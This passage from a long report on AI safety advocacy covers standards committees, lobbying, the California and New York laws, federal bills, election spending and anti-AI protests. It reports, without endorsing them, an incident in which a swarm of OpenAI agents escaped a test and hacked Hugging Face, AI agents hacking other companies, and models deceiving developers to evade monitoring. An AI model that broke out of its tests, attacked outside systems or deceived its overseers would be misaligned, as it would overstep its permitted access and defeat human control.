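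Metzinger could report who had asked for the red lines to be removed because he had been in the room, whereas a critic outside the group could only have compared drafts and guessed. Anyone who discloses such things risks not being invited back, which matters more to an organisation that depends on access than to a professor with a secure post.

A single departure from JTC 21 would probably harm the industry even less than Access Now's did. If ANEC left, the working groups would keep drafting with one fewer objector. A joint departure by the four EU-funded organisations could be more awkward, because CEN and CENELEC have to report to the Commission every six months on how they have ensured that such groups can take part effectively, and the Commission can write its own specifications if it finds the finished standards inadequate. The four could threaten to leave as a way to bargain over a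 particular clause, but leaving would also remove some of the people most likely to notice the next bad definition of risk.

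## Lobbying, lawmaking and elections

Standards committees can only fill in the details of laws that legislators have passed, so many AI safety advocates lobby legislators. They brief politicians in private, draft bills and find experts to testify. A bill needs a sponsor, a committee willing to consider it, time for debate and a majority, usually in two chambers. In the United States, a governor or the president can still veto it. Most bills fail because the people who control the timetable never schedule a vote.

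Politicians who agree with AI safety advocates may still do nothing. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI's leaders think her answer was typical. Politicians who take up extinction risk have to quarrel with an industry that their own governments may be courting, and they will look foolish if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. If no voter has ever raised the subject with them, they get nothing in return. A good briefing can persuade them that the danger is real, but it doesn't make acting any easier politically. Letters from several hundred constituents would give them a reason to act, because ignoring the letters could lose them votes.

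PauseAI's tool lets people email their representatives in under a minute, and in its first campaign supporters in fourteen countries sent thousands of messages. Such a quick email is weak evidence of how the sender will vote, though large numbers may still make an impression. PauseAI also raises money to organise such campaigns, so it has an interest in believing that briefings are not enough. Governments restricted human cloning without a mass movement, as PauseAI's leaders accept, but no large industry depended on cloning people.

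### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI has tested what briefings can achieve without a mass following. It began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and employs about three advisers on British policy. They write to MPs and peers, meet those who reply and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The blogger lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, reports that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list also sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to only an estimated five to ten signatures. Most of these figures come from ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to a group that works with it.

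The campaign's main web page, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, now lists more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. Few campaigns have recruited politicians so quickly with so few staff. But a signature commits a politician to very little, as one of lgonza's comparisons shows. In 2005 Friends of the Earth started the Big Ask, a campaign for a law limiting Britain's carbon emissions. Some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and within 18 months the government had announced a bill, which became the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI's task is harder, because Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and most politicians already accepted that the climate was changing. Still, ControlAI has mostly persuaded backbenchers rather than the government.

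In September 2026 one of those backbenchers, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that it would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, which the bill defines by the ability to overpower or evade the British authorities. The government would also monitor and restrict the "precursors" that could be used to build such a system. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance of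 getting much beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

The government also rejected a "kill switch" amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who supports ControlAI. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* gives the official reason, that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Ministers hear far more from the industry than from its critics. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 recorded meetings about AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

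At the end of November, Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement through the G20. He referred to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, so it is unclear whether ControlAI contributed. A few days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out compulsory testing. He argued in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Britain might lose access to American and Chinese models if it tried to regulate them. ControlAI's campaign has so far produced a bill and several debates, but no law has passed.

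### What California and New York gave up to pass a law

American advocates have won laws only in the states, and only after giving up the strongest parts of their bills. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which in California means it helped write and promote it. The bill would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have allowed the state to sue them if a model caused a catastrophe.

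After the industry objected, Wiener dropped several provisions in August 2024, including a new state agency, criminal penalties for lying to the government, and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

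After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener followed many of their recommendations in his next bill, SB 53. He left out SB 1047's liability and shutdown rules, and before the final votes he also removed a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

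Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. The state cannot block a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous to release. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic weakened its framework in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

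New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions, but later in the process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, agreed to replace most of the text with rules close to California's. The agreement removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors did get a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and a new state office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

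These laws mostly require companies to do what the leading ones had already promised. They still have some value, because a company can no longer stop publishing its safety plans and risks a fine if it breaks its own published rules. The definition of a reportable incident is also fairly broad. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it includes a model deceiving its developer to evade control or monitoring. But the advocates did not win a power to stop a dangerous model, which was the main thing SB 1047's supporters and the RAISE Act's sponsors had wanted from the beginning.

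### The attempts to override the states

Technology companies and the Trump administration would rather have one set of federal rules, or none, than different rules in each state. Congress can do this by preemption, passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. In spring 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee rewrote it to make federal broadband money conditional on a state's compliance. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. AI safety groups had lobbied against it, but so had child-safety campaigners, state attorneys general and Republican governors, so the safety groups can claim only part of the credit. Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order,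 but he can have the Justice Department challenge it in court.

The next attempt offered safety advocates something in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given large developers their first binding federal safety duties and barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become federal matters. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good without narrower preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's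 attention to catastrophic risk in comments that ArcaMax published, but saw no reason to give up the states' power to pass their own safeguards.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and narrowed the preemption. The bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. It then waited for a committee hearing. Eleven other bills from the original draft got through a House committee that month, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

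Advocates of a ban also found sponsors. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

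### Trump asks the companies to police themselves

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower development that same month. Trump replied that no industry had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt it, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations, a voluntary accord of 308 words. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles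 Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026).

The accord is no more enforceable than the promises companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. It does call for outside audits, which Wiener had to remove from SB 53, and the White House has told developers to hire their auditors by 31 December. The text also leaves room for Congress to turn these steps into law later. Advocates can use that sentence when they lobby, but legislators who want to avoid a vote can just as easily cite the accord as a reason to wait.

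Three stronger bills were before Congress by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
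| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Government approval before any release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what supporters of a pause want, because it would let the government forbid a company to fully automate its AI research. But the commerce secretary would get only emergency powers at first, and most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, that delay would allow as much progress as three years once did.

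None of the three bills would preempt, or override, stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Leaving out preemption may lose support, however. Obernolte co-wrote the version of the FRONTIER Act that included it but has not put his name to the version without it, though Trahan is still talking to him. Preemption is one of the few things that safety advocates can offer Republicans and the industry in return for binding rules. Advocates may have to decide how strong a federal law must be to justify giving up the states' power to go further.

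### The money and the 2026 elections

The AI industry began spending on elections after its critics began winning state laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 and campaigns for light federal rules in place of state ones. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want regulation. Public First, the main electoral campaign for regulating frontier AI companies, had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, which is one of those companies.

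Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped him by making him better known. By the primary in June 2026, Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million for him. He lost, but this doesn't prove that the industry's spending caused his defeat, because he began well behind and had nearly twice as much AI money on his side. Even so, other legislators have now seen that sponsoring an AI safety law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

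Leading the Future also lost some of its support over the attack on Bores. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million. By autumn, both networks were keeping out of most close races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

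NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won in November (85 per cent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). But Leading the Future spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats, and it lost most of its competitive races. It and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. It also could not count on the winners' support. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

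Public First's winning candidates included Wiener; Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law; and Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Maloy had already introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks, so she was probably an ally before Public First supported her, but its support helped keep her in Congress.

The Democrats took both chambers, and many of their candidates had attacked AI companies or data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The 56 per cent figure covers AI and data centres together, so it can't show how many people voted on the dangers of advanced AI. A voter who is angry about electricity bills might be satisfied with a local ban on data centres,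 which would leave companies free to train the same models elsewhere.

Public hostility to AI has probably helped advocates more in Congress than in the states. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, when polls already showed wide support for regulation but few politicians had won or lost an election over AI. Wiener, Bores and the groups advising them got those laws passed by negotiating with governors and companies. The federal bills became stronger and lost their preemption clauses within a month of the 2026 election. Public hostility is one likely reason, but politicians had also seen AI agents hack other companies that summer and heard the heads of the leading AI companies ask for a slowdown.

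Bricmont's condition of more public support is now much closer to being met in the United States, but the timetable and the veto remain obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to pass any of the three bills, and eleven to override a veto by Trump.

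## Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. A march can provide some evidence that voters care about AI. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that demonstrators try to display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They behave respectably, carry matching banners, turn out in large crowds, and put up with rain or the risk of arrest. Tilly thought a lot of one quality could make up for too little of another, so forty AI researchers might impress a minister as much as a thousand people who know little about the subject. But a crowd that visibly lacks one of the four, for example because it is fighting the police, can lose the benefit of the other three.

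Blockaders try to disrupt the target's operations directly by keeping staff or customers out, which a handful of people can do if the building has few doors. Hunger strikers cause almost no disruption. They show extreme commitment and hope that the target, or somebody whose opinion the target values, will not want them to come to harm. A government has a duty of care towards prisoners who refuse food, but a company has no such duty to a hunger striker outside its office, so it can wait.

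### What the protesters asked for and what they got

The table covers the main protests over advanced AI between June 2025 and December 2026, with a range where counts conflict.

| Date and place | Group | Turnout | Demand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025, London | PauseAI | Dozens, about 60 by one count | Google DeepMind should keep its Seoul promises | 60 MPs and peers repeated the complaint; Google denied it |
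| September 2025, San Francisco and London | Three hunger strikers | 3 | Anthropic should stop; DeepMind should stop if others do | None from Anthropic's chief executive |
| 28 February 2026, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Chief executives should publicly back a pause | None reported |
| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count | A conditional pause | None direct |
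| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | 200 to 400 | A conditional pause | None direct |
| 17 September 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens | A pause, a treaty and a local state of emergency | None reported |
| 20 October 2026, 50 American cities | Irreplaceable (Freeze AI Now) | About two dozen outside OpenAI | A freeze until Congress regulates | No federal law by December |
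| 19 November 2026, San Francisco and New York | Ban RSI, Stop AI and others | 36 to more than 100 in San Francisco, about 30 in New York | A ban on AI that improves itself | Arrests in both cities |
| 21 November 2026, London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 | A halt to frontier development, tighter rules | None direct |
| 5 December 2026, London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Regulation led by the public | None reported |

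The two figures for London in February measure different things. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug's 500 includes everyone who came during the day, some only for the discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 marchers. The July estimates conflict. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put the crowd at about 400, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its lower figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, reported only "hundreds". For London in November, News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported hundreds of marchers and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) roughly 1,000.

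Even the highest of these numbers is small for London, which regularly sees marches of tens of thousands. But turnout there has grown quickly, from a few dozen to perhaps 1,000 in 17 months. Some of the growth comes from coalitions, which add numbers but make the marchers less united. Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported the December march, and opponents of local data centres travelled to it from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In San Francisco in July, marchers complained about rents and job losses as well as extinction. Freeze AI Now had a single slogan, but its San Francisco rally called on Congress to act, while an organiser quoted in Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* wanted a moratorium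 in Colorado and limits on data centres there. Politicians can learn from such crowds that many people dislike what is happening, but not which law would satisfy them.

The protesters' worthiness is also mixed. They include AI researchers and former employees of the companies, whom officials might expect to know the subject. But in July, Michaël Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives at Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whom he was asking for a promise.

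The clearest official response followed one of the smallest protests. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. In June, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's offices, arguing that the delay broke the promises Google had made in Seoul. In August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter from PauseAI that repeated the accusation and asked for safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The complaint suited politicians because it rested on a written promise and a release date, and they could sign without taking a position on human extinction. But PauseAI had also lobbied for the signatures, and the politicians might have signed without a protest.

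### Three hunger strikes

Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's co-founder, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). On the first day he delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and do everything he could to end the race. Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. Trazzi ended his fast within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop.

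Reichstadter fasted for 30 days. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that he heard nothing from Amodei and stopped when, in his words, his "body was beginning to shut down". If the strikes were meant to make Amodei feel responsible for a stranger's health, they failed, but they did attract attention from journalists in several countries. The San Francisco Standard reported that Reichstadter and Sheremet discussed their tactics by video call. Trazzi later organised marches.

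Trazzi had asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Trazzi reasoned that if enough leaders said so in public, they would have the beginnings of a coordinated pause. This conditional pledge became the main demand of Stop the AI Race.

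### The promise to pause if everyone else does

By March 2026 the group had made its demand stricter, and now wanted every chief executive to promise to pause the development of frontier models, not just their release, if every other laboratory did the same. The difference matters because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to speed up its own research.

Hassabis had come closest to agreeing. In an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he answered "I think so" when the conversation turned to a collective pause. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January. According to notes by Stellar Moments, he also said on a Davos panel that he would prefer "a slightly slower pace", but that this would take international coordination, which geopolitics made extremely difficult.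 The organisers of the March protest, quoted by SFist, report that Amodei said at Davos he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race.

The organisers fairly present Hassabis's answer as openness to a conditional pause. They also point out that they had demanded this of DeepMind the previous September. Nobody has shown that Chang raised the subject because of the hunger strike, but the demand was at least one that a chief executive could accept in an interview without alarming his shareholders. His answer does not bind Google, which owns DeepMind. He also did not say which companies would have to stop, for how long, or who would check.

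The organisers' other precedent, OpenAI's charter, is weaker. In it, the company promised to stop competing with a rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) first, but only if that rival shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety. OpenAI would then help the rival build it, so the charter does not commit the company to a pause.

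Between June and September 2026, the chief executives moved much closer to the marchers' position. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in early June for slowing or suspending development, and that Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Also in July, Hassabis proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown (Business Standard, *From AI race to AI brakes*). On 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The exchange took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On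 the same day, Altman suggested to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that a coordinated plan might come soon.

None of the four made the promise Trazzi wanted, and Amodei came close to ruling it out. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it.

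In July, Stop the AI Race worded the promise so that a company would have to pause only if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly" did so. If one laboratory in China did not credibly pause, no other company would have to, and getting all the Chinese companies to agree is impossible, according to SFist. It therefore seems odd at first that nobody would make the promise, since a chief executive could do so and expect never to have to pause.

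Companies still have reasons to refuse to make a conditional promise to stop. Once several had said they would stop together, governments would find it easier to make them do so, and investors might begin to wonder when it would happen. It is also unclear whether antitrust authorities would let rivals agree to slow down. And there is no accepted way to tell whether a company on another continent is secretly training a model. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this. Without such tools, a conditional promise would only express an intention, and a company that wanted to continue could always say that it did not trust the others.

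The protesters can claim only a small part of the credit for the executives' change of mind. Amodei attributed his mainly to AI's growing ability to improve itself and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share code. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently by themselves or do serious harm. His explanation fits the timing better than the marches do, but he also has a reason not to credit the protesters, since doing so could encourage more protests outside his office. Stop the AI Race had marched on all four executives' companies by September, so there is no company without a march to compare them with.

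### A chain on OpenAI's door

Stop AI's blockades belong to a tradition of civil resistance that UnHerd associates with Extinction Rebellion. On 22 February 2025, the group's members locked a chain across the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, and the chain was soon removed. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests for trespassing, although the group had said at least six people would risk arrest.

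The blockade probably disrupted OpenAI very little. It took place on a Saturday afternoon, and most of the company's staff need only a laptop to work. Its models run in data centres far from San Francisco, so customers would have noticed nothing even if the blockade had lasted a week. Blockading a port or a slaughterhouse stops the business from operating, but protesters would have to shut down an AI company's computers to have the same effect.

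The prosecution of Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the blockaders, gave Stop AI another chance for publicity. She was the first of its members to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter, testified as an expert witness. About 20 members came to a press conference on the steps of City Hall before the first hearing. Gazetteer SF, which had received the group's press release, was the only news outlet there.

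The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts: trespassing, unlawful assembly, obstructing a business and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge dismissed the obstruction charge on First Amendment free-speech grounds. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and to fines she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She was 69 when she reported to jail in August, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

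In Tilly's terms this was a strong display. A 69-year-old former college professor who goes to jail for her beliefs is hard to dismiss as a hooligan, and her sentence got news coverage abroad that the blockade had not. But the verdict also helped the protesters' opponents. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", although these protesters had sat down in front of a door. Kaufmyn said she was "really disappointed in humans" because the jurors had convicted even after hearing Russell's evidence.

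*Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that Stop AI's members blocked the entrance to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, and that police arrested four people. The blockade could not affect the trading, which took place on the Nasdaq exchange in New York. A lawful rally outside the same building called for a global ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO* relays the Guardian's count of about three dozen people by 11 a.m., while International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* says that more than 100 took part. The speakers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable to warn the public about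 AI, doubted that the rally would influence Anthropic's employees, some of whom he thought had accepted the company's approach too readily.

### Pull the Plug interrupts a dinner

Pull the Plug disrupts events rather than buildings. The Guardian followed one of its cells for a report in October 2026, which Formosa Deportiva reposted. Four members met in a bar near Waterloo Bridge to plan how to interrupt a technology industry dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was to speak. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, filmed while two others unfurled a banner and shouted. Staff wrestled them out of the room, and they posted the video on Instagram.

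The protest disrupted the diners' evening for only a few minutes. The group's main aim was the video. A month earlier, one of its members had climbed on a chair at an AI conference in London and made a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in the Washington Post. That is a lot of attention for one speech from an organisation of about 300 people. It is less clear what the group wanted viewers to do next. In its *About Us*, Pull The Plug promises to set up its own citizens' assembly if ministers prefer to listen to lobbyists, but the assembly's decisions would not be binding.

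Pull the Plug's organisers say that an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry supports the group. Technology insiders also fund several other campaigns against rapid AI development. They don't necessarily control the campaigns they fund, but a group that demands public control over technology companies would be more convincing if it named its donor.

### Bad news and new members

PauseAI has grown faster after alarming news about AI. According to the Guardian, whose figures are also cited in srednja.hr's Croatian summary, *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face hack. In September they reached 681, nearly 14 times the rate before the hack, in the week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By October, PauseAI was a confederation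 of groups in 17 countries, and Maxime Fournes, its global chief executive, said many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give it far more of their time.

The news seems to have driven the protests more than the other way round. PauseAI had no part in the hack or in Coxon's decision, and sign-ups jumped within days of each. Some people may also have joined after seeing one of the protests it held in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI could not have signed up 681 volunteers in a frightening week without already having a website and people to answer emails.

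It is easy to give protesters too much credit, because bad news also moves the people they are trying to influence. PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street on 21 November, and by the end of the month the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning of a "dangerous tipping point". But ETV Bharat reports that Burnham called for urgent regulation after attackers had used AI in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack would have given him a reason to speak even without the march.

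Signing up is also much easier than attending. Eight days after Coxon resigned, and five days after Amodei's essay, Stop the AI Race drew only dozens of marchers in San Francisco, fewer than in March or July. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* notes that the route passed Dreamforce, a conference with about 43,000 visitors where Altman and Amodei were among the speakers. The march was on a Thursday, when many sympathisers were presumably at work, whereas those in March and July were on Saturdays. Even so, the turnout suggests that few people who feared AI were yet willing to give up a working day to protest.

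### Threats and attacks

A few opponents of AI have threatened or used violence. After Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner in November 2025, San Francisco police warned that he might be dangerous, and OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. When Kaufmyn went on trial the following year, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since, and she used the group's livestream to beg him to get in touch.

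In April 2026, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The same month, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for a data centre. In September, vandals in Montreal smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute, and a nearby software company, and left graffiti calling for people to burn data centres. Far-left and anarchist groups have also claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany.

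The main protest organisations, including Stop AI, PauseAI US and Pull the Plug, all commit to nonviolence. Some critics think such promises are not enough. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in Fortune (2026) that when Eliezer Yudkowsky and others keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a frightened young follower does something extreme. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, answered in the same article that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology with groups that want to regulate or pause it.

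Weiss-Blatt may be right that talk of extinction can push an unstable person towards violence, but protesters are not the only people who talk that way. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at 25 per cent. If such warnings are dangerous, theirs are probably the most persuasive, because they are building the technology. Fear of extinction also cannot explain the shooting in Indianapolis, which was about a building. Lubrano told the Guardian in October that more people could turn to violence if nobody meets their demands for accountability and democratic control. On that view, lawful marches might prevent some attacks by giving angry people something else to do, though this is as hard to prove as Weiss-Blatt's claim.

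Nobody appears to have measured how the attacks affected public support. PauseAI recruited faster in the months after the petrol bomb than before it, but people who volunteer for a protest group are unlikely to be typical of the public. A good survey would have to ask separately about AI regulation and about the protesters, because people horrified by an attack on someone's home may stop supporting the movement but still want the government to restrain his company.

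## Resignations, staff revolts and boycotts

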